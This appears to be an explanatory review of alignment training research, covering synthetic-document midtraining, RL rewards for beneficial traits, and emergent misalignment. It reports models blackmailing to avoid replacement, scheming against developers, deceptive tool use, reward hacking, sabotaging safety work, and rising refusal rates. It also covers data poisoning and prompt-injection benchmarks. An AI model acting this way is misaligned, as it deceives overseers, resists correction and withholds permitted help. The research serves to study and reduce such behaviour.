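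Good examples weren't always enough. When Chen and colleagues let the agents use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, the best method closed just 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score, even though the agents could construct almost any data. This rose to 18.7% when the agents could also use self-distillation, which trains the model to match its own word probabilities from a cleaner situation, such as one where the user has expressed no opinion. With no restriction on the method, the agents reached 26.4%. These figures come from one small model and a single run for each condition, and the researchers did not test these models on the unseen benchmark.

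The choice of test mattered as much as it had for Claude. Agents that optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes) closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and worsened the result on another. In the main experiments, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, which reduced the benefit of such narrow solutions.

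The search also had side effects that its checks could miss. The best method for each of the ten faults lowered the model's instruction-following score, in five cases by about 10 to 12 percentage points, but the capability check usually rejected only larger drops. Checks for excessive refusal had a clearer effect. When agents tried to correct all ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable version scored 21.6 on a combined safety measure. Another version scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

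## Training on documents before fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can change a model's behaviour without giving it any responses to imitate. Developers usually apply it as midtraining, before the model learns to answer as a chat assistant.

The documents change how the model predicts an AI character will act in situations that chat fine-tuning doesn't cover. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct comes partly from science fiction, training on texts about well-behaved AIs should reduce it, even if the texts don't describe the test situations.

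If training works like Bayesian updating, the documents a model sees before fine-tuning set the starting odds between two characters, and a later example that both characters were equally likely to write leaves those odds unchanged. The documents should therefore matter most where fine-tuning has no relevant examples or only ambiguous ones, and least where its examples clearly favour one character.

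### From a constitution to a tested model

Anthropic's process starts with its constitution for Claude. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. It then drafts several documents for each of several thousand subtypes. A new instance of Claude rewrites each draft while referring to the constitution, and a final step scores the results and discards those that conflict with the constitution. The instructions call for a variety of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and forbid invented facts about the outside world, which the model might learn as true.

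Researchers often mix such documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text so that the model doesn't forget what it knows. They then fine-tune the model on general conversations so that it responds as an assistant, and test it in situations that the documents don't describe. They compare it with a control model that receives either no document training or training on the same amount of unrelated text.

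Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the document format matters by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the information from the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, although the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. They suspect that models are already adapted to learning facts from documents, whereas training on chats full of unfamiliar facts may reinforce making things up in the assistant's replies.

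### Pretraining on texts about good and bad AIs

The most controlled evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the texts about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For some models, about 1% of the data in both stages consisted of synthetic documents, either about AIs that behaved well or about AIs that behaved badly.

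The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the first AI's own goals. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AIs in comparable scenarios, with reasons for the choice each AI made. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

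Without synthetic documents, the model chose the misaligned option in 45% of the article questions. Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered this rate to 9%, a shift of 2.1 in log-odds, and documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, a shift of 0.24. Removing most texts about AI lowered the rate to 31%, so it worked less well than adding documents about well-behaved AIs. Those documents also lowered the rate on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

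A starting rate of 45% is close to the 50% error rate expected from random guessing between two options, so it may reflect a model that has learned little about how an AI should behave. Teaching such a model an expectation is probably easier than reversing one it has already learned.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared. "At the end" in the table means a short extra stage after midtraining, with a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and included safety examples.

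| Documents added | Tokens of documents | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Good AIs, at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% |
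| Bad AIs, at the end | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% |

Before post-training, adding 0.5 billion tokens at the end of pretraining had a larger effect than spreading 5.5 billion throughout it. After post-training, the two approaches gave similar results for the good documents. A developer with a finished base model can therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining.

Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout its initial training made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may explain some of these differences.

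The good documents reduced average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed broad personality traits such as extraversion.

Both kinds of fiction the researchers tried worked far less well than the documents based on test scenarios. One was 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and the other was 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. The novels averaged about 169,000 tokens each, much of it plot and scenery, so little of their text was about AI conduct. But the scenario documents also resembled the test far more closely, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

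### Stories that worked better

Anthropic had more success with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues gave a pretrained model the constitution and had it write stories about superintelligent AIs that live up to it. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on general chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less in the misconduct tests than one trained without the stories, although the stories didn't target blackmail or any other behaviour in the tests.

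Kutasov and colleagues later wrote about 12,000 more stories, totalling 30 million tokens, in which the AI shows what they call good mental health. It sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts as it does so. Many of the stories are about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. Adding these stories to the documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have a similar effect.

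These stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and showed the AI's decisions throughout, which may be why they worked when the rewritten novels did not. Anthropic's models were probably also better at applying a story to an unfamiliar situation than a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

Training on a large set of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, a shift of 2.1 in log-odds. In a separate comparison of dataset sizes, training on more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million.

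Training on documents takes many tokens for the size of its effect. A shift of about 1.5 from 300 million tokens is 0.005 per million, compared with 1.1 per million for the ethical advice that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4. The models, starting rates and tests differ, so the ratio of roughly 200 to 1 is only a rough guide. Documents also have a different purpose, since a developer can use them to describe a whole character before knowing which situations will cause trouble.

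Kutasov and colleagues think a model is unlikely to learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, because the models that recalled it best also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. But these models had trained on different numbers of tokens, and more training could have improved all three results independently. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that knowing the constitution caused the better behaviour.

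### How documents change what later examples teach

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied how training on documents affects a model's response to later fine-tuning. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about a Model Spec, a text that describes how a model should behave. The spec explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as valuing affordability in one version and as preferring American things in the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those cheese preferences.

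The model with the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats.

The Bayesian picture can account for both findings. Suppose, using invented figures, that after the affordability documents there is a 16% probability that the assistant values affordability, a 4% probability that it values American things, and an 80% probability that it values neither. If the cheese chats are ten times as likely to come from an assistant with either value as from one with neither, the probabilities become 57%, 14% and 29%. The chats make both values more likely by the same factor, so affordability remains four times as likely as American things because of the documents.

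Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar effect in a fictional world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can choose the cheapest crew to increase profit or follow a charter based on fairness. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

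However, the effect proved less consistent when they repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They tested whether documents and examples achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, this requires

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. In Llama, the effect appeared for American values but not for affordability. These results suggest that the original finding depends on the model, but they don't refute it, because Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring and ran each case only once.

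The results on misconduct are stronger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about accepting replacement and not letting ends justify means, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on simple conversations that complied with it. They tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced.

| Model | Original | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
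| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, the examples alone shifted the log-odds by 0.8, and the documents and examples together shifted them by 3.7. Baines and colleagues independently confirmed this when they tested the released models, measuring 3% and 11% for the combined method.

Documents can also reduce the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues tested this with 41 million tokens of documents and between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach a similar misconduct rate. Qwen3 needed about one-sixtieth as much when the examples contained no written reasoning, and one-tenth as much when they did. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct even without the documents. A developer who has many such examples may therefore gain little from the documents,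 at least on this test.

### Behaviour that no example shows

The main hope for midtraining is that it will teach models behaviour that developers can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this with a seven-clause charter. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Every model learned those five, including the control that had never trained on the charter. For the other two clauses, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

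Many of the documents contained worked cases in which an AI applied a clause. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models. Documents can therefore act partly as demonstrations in another format. This affects how to interpret the experiments by Tice and by Anthropic, whose documents contain no chats for the model to copy but also describe AIs making good choices.

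Researchers have also used documents to limit the damage from bad training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave only in a special context, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that word in the system prompt. The misalignment rate on questions unlike the training data, tested without the word, was 17%, compared with 41% for a model not trained on the documents. But the method did not work reliably in models with 30 or 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the special context brought back some of the misconduct. A simpler method, explicitly requesting bad advice in the prompt during fine-tuning, worked about as well or better.

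*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar attempt, in which Llama 3.3 70B was trained on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good conduct. The training did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model learned to reward hack.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of documents from Tice and colleagues' collection on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on none. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

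On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The pattern changed on seven chat tests, which included deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use. The models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on good documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on bad documents did better on concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the control on all seven. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat at impossible coding tasks.

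The documents about bad AIs did not make the model behave worse, as they should have if the documents worked only by changing what the model expects AIs to do. OpenAI suggests that both sets made questions of good and bad AI conduct more prominent to the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour during RL. OpenAI also says both sets may have made the model better at recognising tests.

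A researcher on the original study replied that the differences on the multiple-choice questions had lasted through a lot of RL, and that some agentic results had also improved where the tests resembled the documents. The researcher accepted that descriptions of conduct seem to transfer less easily to agents, and that most of the effect in OpenAI's test probably came from making the concepts more prominent rather than from selecting a character. But the team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and the researcher expected better documents to have a much larger effect on agents.

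Which of the two explanations applies may depend on how similar the test questions are to the documents. In both studies, good and bad examples pushed models in opposite directions on questions much like those in the documents. On less similar questions, the choice an AI makes in a document seems to matter less than whether the document discusses such choices at all.

### Why the two laboratories' results differ

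Anthropic saw large improvements and OpenAI did not, but the amount of text can't explain the difference, since both used at least 300 million tokens. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because blackmail, the main test in Anthropic's document experiments, was one of the few tests where OpenAI's good documents led to clearly better behaviour than the bad ones.

The documents' content is one likely reason for the remaining difference. OpenAI's documents described various AIs in particular scenarios. Anthropic's documents, which it revised and filtered over several rounds, described one character, Claude, along with its values and reasons. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that explaining values helps. They compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer specs of equal length, one that also explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules instead.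 Qwen2.5 misused its own rules to justify harmful acts 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Both longer specs also reduced misconduct overall.

Chat examples of good conduct may also have made a difference. After training on the documents, Anthropic used general chat data from its production training, and it also trained some versions on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour or of Claude discussing its values. OpenAI's fine-tuning focused on reasoning tasks and left out safety. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents and examples together had a much larger effect than either alone, perhaps because the model needs examples to connect the character in the documents with the assistant it is being trained to act as.

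The RL stages also rewarded different things. Kutasov and colleagues used RL that rewarded harmless behaviour to train four versions of a small Claude model. Three had already trained on constitution documents, and the benefit of the documents lasted throughout the RL. But this RL pushed in the same direction as the documents, and the version without documents also improved. It was therefore a weaker test of whether the benefit lasts than RL that rewards only success at a task, as OpenAI's did, or RL that rewards misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

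Baines and colleagues tested a case between these extremes, using RL on the ambiguous ship assignments, where following the charter and saving money earned the same reward. After supervised fine-tuning on these assignments, a Gemma 4 model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than the control. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew. When the model could reason first, it still knew the charter, often using its concepts to narrow the options and sometimes quoting it word for word, but it then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

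Clear evidence in fine-tuning can also outweigh the documents, as the Bayesian picture predicts. 164 conflicting examples among the 8,192 reversed the model's preference for the charter. No experiment has yet separated the effects of the documents, the chat examples and the RL. That would require training one model on Anthropic's documents followed by OpenAI's capability-only RL, and another on OpenAI's documents followed by RL for harmlessness.

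### The number of documents or their share

It is also unclear whether a developer who doubles the amount of pretraining text needs twice as many documents about AI conduct. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting a hidden behaviour takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however much other text the model is trained on. Tice and colleagues leave open whether this also holds for a model's general expectations about AI. It may not, because little other text affects how a model responds to a rare phrase, while a document about a trustworthy AI competes with everything else the model has learned about AIs.

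Their own results show that the effect doesn't depend only on the number of documents. The same 0.5 billion tokens made up 1% of midtraining in one model and half of the short final stage in another. Before post-training, the first model made misaligned choices 6% of the time and the second 1%. The second model saw the documents later as well as in a larger share, so the comparison can't separate the effect of share from that of timing.

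The researchers also filtered out most other texts about AI while keeping the number of good documents fixed. Misaligned choices fell from 9% to 4% in the model given good documents throughout and from 6% to 2% in the one given them only in midtraining, but rose from 1% to 3% in the one given them at the end. After post-training, filtering made no consistent difference. The rates had also settled fairly early in midtraining, which suggests that far fewer than 0.5 billion tokens might have been enough.

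## How far reinforcement learning moves dispositions

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on responses that it writes itself, whereas prompts, fine-tuning examples and documents give it text that a developer has chosen. RL can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally, and the model learns from a score for each response instead of a full demonstration.

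### What a score can teach

Suppose a model shows a desirable behaviour in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and a program scores those responses 1 and all others 0. In RL, the model would receive a reward only about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas every demonstration in an SFT dataset would show the behaviour.

In the simple case of a model with two options, one SFT example raises the log-odds of the desired option by 2η(1−π), where π is its current probability and η is the learning rate. A scored response has the same effect if it earns the reward and no effect if it doesn't, so the average increase is

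2ηπ(1−π)

When a model shows a behaviour 0.1% of the time (π = 0.001), a reinforcement learning step increases that rate by only a thousandth as much as an SFT step. The gap narrows as the behaviour becomes more common. With small steps, raising the rate from 0.1% to 50% takes about 130 times as many scored responses as it would demonstrations, and about nine tenths of those responses are needed just to reach 1%. A developer who stopped early could easily conclude that the reward had no effect.

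Many developers use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If every response gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. With eight responses per prompt and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99% of groups contain no success, so developers often begin with demonstrations. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which applies RL to tasks that a program can check, gives the same reason, that such training can only reinforce attempts that occasionally succeed.

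A pass-or-fail score also provides at most one bit of information per response, and only about 0.01 bits on average when successes are this rare. If the model gives each token of a 300-token demonstration a probability of one half, the demonstration carries 300 bits. Most of those bits concern wording rather than the disposition, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of SFT.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. They maximise the average score minus β times the divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If responses showing behaviour A score r_A and the others score r_B, ideal training would end with a shift in log-odds of

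(r_A − r_B)/β

With a score difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the shift is 2, which raises a rate of 0.1% to only 0.7%. With β = 0.1, the shift is 10 and the rate rises to 96%. If the two kinds of response score the same, the formula gives no shift, however long training lasts. Real models can still change in ways the score doesn't measure, because all responses share the same weights.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

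OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct in some conversations improves a model's conduct elsewhere. A language model wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. The control model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard mixture.

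After 200 steps, the model trained on the traits scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the control. It also did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3. In one example, a user who is about to stop taking a sedative asks only for calming films. The control recommended some, while the trait-trained model first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The trait data made up only five per cent of the training data, or about ten steps' worth.

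Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a model with the 5% share made up only of conversations about health. It did better than the control on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. In another run they left out health and science, and the model still improved on health tests. Overlap between training and test subjects therefore can't explain the gains.

The most informative control kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with trait rewards improved significantly on seven. As the formula with r_A and r_B would suggest, the change came from the reward score rather than the topics of the conversations.

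Three of the tests report rates of misconduct, which allow a comparison in log-odds:

| Test | Standard RL | With trait rewards | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming against developers or users | 68.0% | 39.4% | 1.2 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 91.3% | 67.8% | 1.6 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 49.7% | 47.3% | 0.1 |

These shifts are moderate, and the rates remain high. Cheating barely changed here, but a separate score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose substantially, so the result depends on how the researchers measured cheating.

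Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases where neither model refused, and found a gain on 19 of 20 tests, with a mean of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits. On the other 13, the mean gain is about 0.06, and on the scheming test it is almost zero (0.549 and 0.551). Rewarding beneficial traits therefore also improved the answers the model gave when it didn't refuse, but by less than the headline figures.

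The model may also have become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic or similar production data, which are harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. This is evidence of a real change in behaviour, though a smaller one than the average gain of 9.1 points across all 53 tests.

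The training did not damage the abilities that OpenAI tested, unlike some of the SFT experiments with another model's responses. The model scored 76.2% on GPQA, compared with 71.5% for the control, and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4%. RL may have avoided the damage because it trains a model only on its own writing.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the improvement. They told both models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance, then measured their scores on five health and mental health tests. The control's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful adviser improved both models' scores by about 0.09. The trait-trained model was therefore harder to steer towards harmful answers but no less responsive to a helpful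 instruction.

In a second test, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model still gave worse health answers, but its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by only 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.27 to 0.46 for a model that had not gone through RL. The comparison can't show whether the trait rewards made the difference, because the second model had also missed the standard RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any kind of RL might make some behaviour harder to change.

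### When rewards for cheating spread

RL can also make a model behave worse even when no one rewards harm directly. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise it, the researchers first trained models on factual knowledge about reward hacks, then applied RL in environments where such hacks earned a high score. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

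Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect on a small scale in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave 103 coding problems to Llama 3.3 70B. The tests were wrong, so a correct solution would fail and the model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing in the answers the tests expected. Hints in the system prompt mentioned the available tricks, which made the model more likely to find them and gave RL something to reward.

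Training lasted 24 steps with a batch size of 4. By the end, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misconduct rose as they learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. The researchers averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight were scores from an automated audit, and the other two were a blackmail test and a test in which the model could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules. In the five runs with ordinary prompts, this average ended between 0.25 and 0.36.

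The runs that never learned to cheat are a useful comparison, but they might have differed in other ways too, so they don't show that cheating caused the misconduct. A better control used the same coding problems with the loopholes closed. Models trained on it also showed less misconduct, so RL on code was probably not harmful in itself.

More reinforcement learning steps do not always make a model behave worse. When every response in a GRPO group cheats successfully, all the scores are equal and the model stops changing. In related runs, the model first trained on documents that presented cheating as acceptable. It usually learned to cheat within 10 to 15 steps, and its misconduct then stayed level until the end of the run. The transition from rarely cheating to always cheating seems to affect misconduct more than the total number of steps does.

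### Changing the prompt during training

Anthropic's study also tested a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating doesn't lead to other kinds of misconduct. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models' misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

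The Bayesian account that Marks and colleagues propose can explain why the prompt helps. Suppose a dishonest character is ten times as likely as an honest one to cheat on an ordinary task. Each cheat that training reinforces then multiplies the odds of the dishonest character by ten. If the prompt permits cheating, an honest character would be about as likely to cheat as a dishonest one, so each reinforced cheat hardly changes the odds.

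But Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the remedy in the models they tested, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge. The wording can also matter, and permission to cheat may lead a model to cheat sooner. The documents that presented cheating as acceptable did not work as a substitute, since models trained on them ended with higher misconduct scores, between 0.37 and 0.55.

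The prompt also doesn't stop the cheating, so a developer who wants honest work still has to repair the environment. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company did this for a large model that repaired software. The model sometimes downloaded a later version of the program that already contained the fix. Xiaomi added alignment data in midtraining and had a separate agent search the environments for ways to cheat. The company closed the loopholes and repeated the search until the agent found no more.

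### Adding tools that the model never needs

How far the effects of reinforcement learning spread also depends on the situations used in training. Kutasov and colleagues took chats from Anthropic's harmlessness RL in which a user made a harmful request. They added tool definitions and replaced the short or missing system prompts with longer, more varied ones, some of which described a situation that supposedly made the request acceptable. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

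Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4, which had gone through only supervised training, on mixtures with and without the altered chats. The models that received some of these chats improved faster on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing. They call the effect "small but significant" when describing the experiment, but call the reduction in misconduct substantial in their introduction.

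A likely reason is that the tests also contain tools and long system prompts. According to Ren and Sutherland's equation, this similarity would help the model apply what it learned about refusing harmful requests to a setting where it acts on its own. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't separate their effects.

### Comparing the stages of one pipeline

Another way to judge RL is to test the same model after each training stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think models write out their reasoning first.

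| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO and RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO and RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On SORRY-Bench, SFT shifted the Instruct model's log-odds of an unsafe answer by 3.0, and the later stages reversed only 0.3 of that. On AILuminate, SFT shifted them by 2.4, and the later stages reversed 0.8. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL then lowered it somewhat on SORRY-Bench. Rankings of the model's values, based on questions that set one value against another, also changed much more during SFT and DPO than during RL.

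A controlled experiment with smaller models had similar results. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) quickly moved the models towards the most common stance in their training data, although neither of the two datasets was meant to teach a political view. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 in the smallest Llama model, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, 67% of the relevant examples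 were supportive, and training on it made the same model more supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard datasets of preferred and rejected answers. They used DPO, a related method, SimPO, and PPO, an RL method that learns a scoring model from the pairs and then rewards the model's own responses. They report "minimal to no value drift", but some of their results show more drift than that. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

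The changes elsewhere are small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in style or length and take much the same stance. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the opposing answers were preferred.

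PPO still changed almost nothing with these pairs. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. PPO is the only one of the three methods in which the model learns from scores on its own new responses, so the experiment tests only one form of RL. It shows that this common form can be too tightly constrained to change values, but not that RL in general is weak.

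### Whether RL adds little to SFT

Google DeepMind makes the strongest claim for the influence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its researchers applied only Gemini's SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the finished models. The SFT-only and finished models had similar rates of misaligned decisions, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task, and they behaved similarly on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

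One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked whether "SFT" included training a model to imitate its own answers under a special system prompt, which could supply much of the safety training. Another suggested that Gemini's safety RL might be ineffective, in which case removing it would make little difference. RL could also affect dispositions indirectly if an earlier Gemini model that had gone through RL wrote some of the SFT responses, because the new model could acquire dispositions from that RL by imitation.

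The results on Olmo 3 and Gemini are good evidence about what later training did to those models, but weaker evidence about what RL can do, because the size of the change depends on which behaviours receive different scores. OpenAI's trait rewards improved conduct well beyond the conversations that used them, but rewards for general helpfulness on the same conversations did not. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, 24 training steps were enough for misconduct to spread from coding to blackmail.

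How often a model already shows a behaviour also helps to explain why SFT often has the larger effect. A base model may rarely respond as a careful assistant, so it learns much faster from demonstrations than it could from scores on its own attempts. After SFT, the model shows most desirable behaviours often enough for RL to strengthen them, but less is left to correct. Researchers who compare the total shift in each stage are therefore comparing methods applied to models that behaved very differently at the start.

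A fairer comparison of SFT and RL would start both runs from the same checkpoint and use the same situations, training on demonstrations in one run and on scores in the other. Kutasov and colleagues come closest. They used their scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave in both SFT and RL, and report similar effects when the RL rewards favoured good conduct. They mention this only in passing, and did most of their experiments with SFT because it let them try new datasets faster.

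## When narrow training changes general conduct

Rewarding a model for cheating on coding problems during RL also made it more willing to blackmail, and supervised fine-tuning can have similar side effects. In the best-known case, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues and colleagues recount, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity.

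A control model trained on secure code did not behave like this. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on the 8 selected questions that had produced the original misalignment rate of about 20%. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code control. The difference is 3.7 in log-odds, although the insecure-code model still answered acceptably more than nine times out of ten.

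This effect differs from the loss of refusals. In the same replication, the insecure-code model refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for both the control and the original model. But the insecure-code model's accuracy on a test of deception was only 26.9%, while the control's was 50.0%. A developer who tested only refusals would have seen almost no change.

### How much bad data it takes

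Betley and colleagues also varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the number of training steps constant. Models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned, so repeating a small set of flawed answers does not have the same effect as training on a large, varied set.

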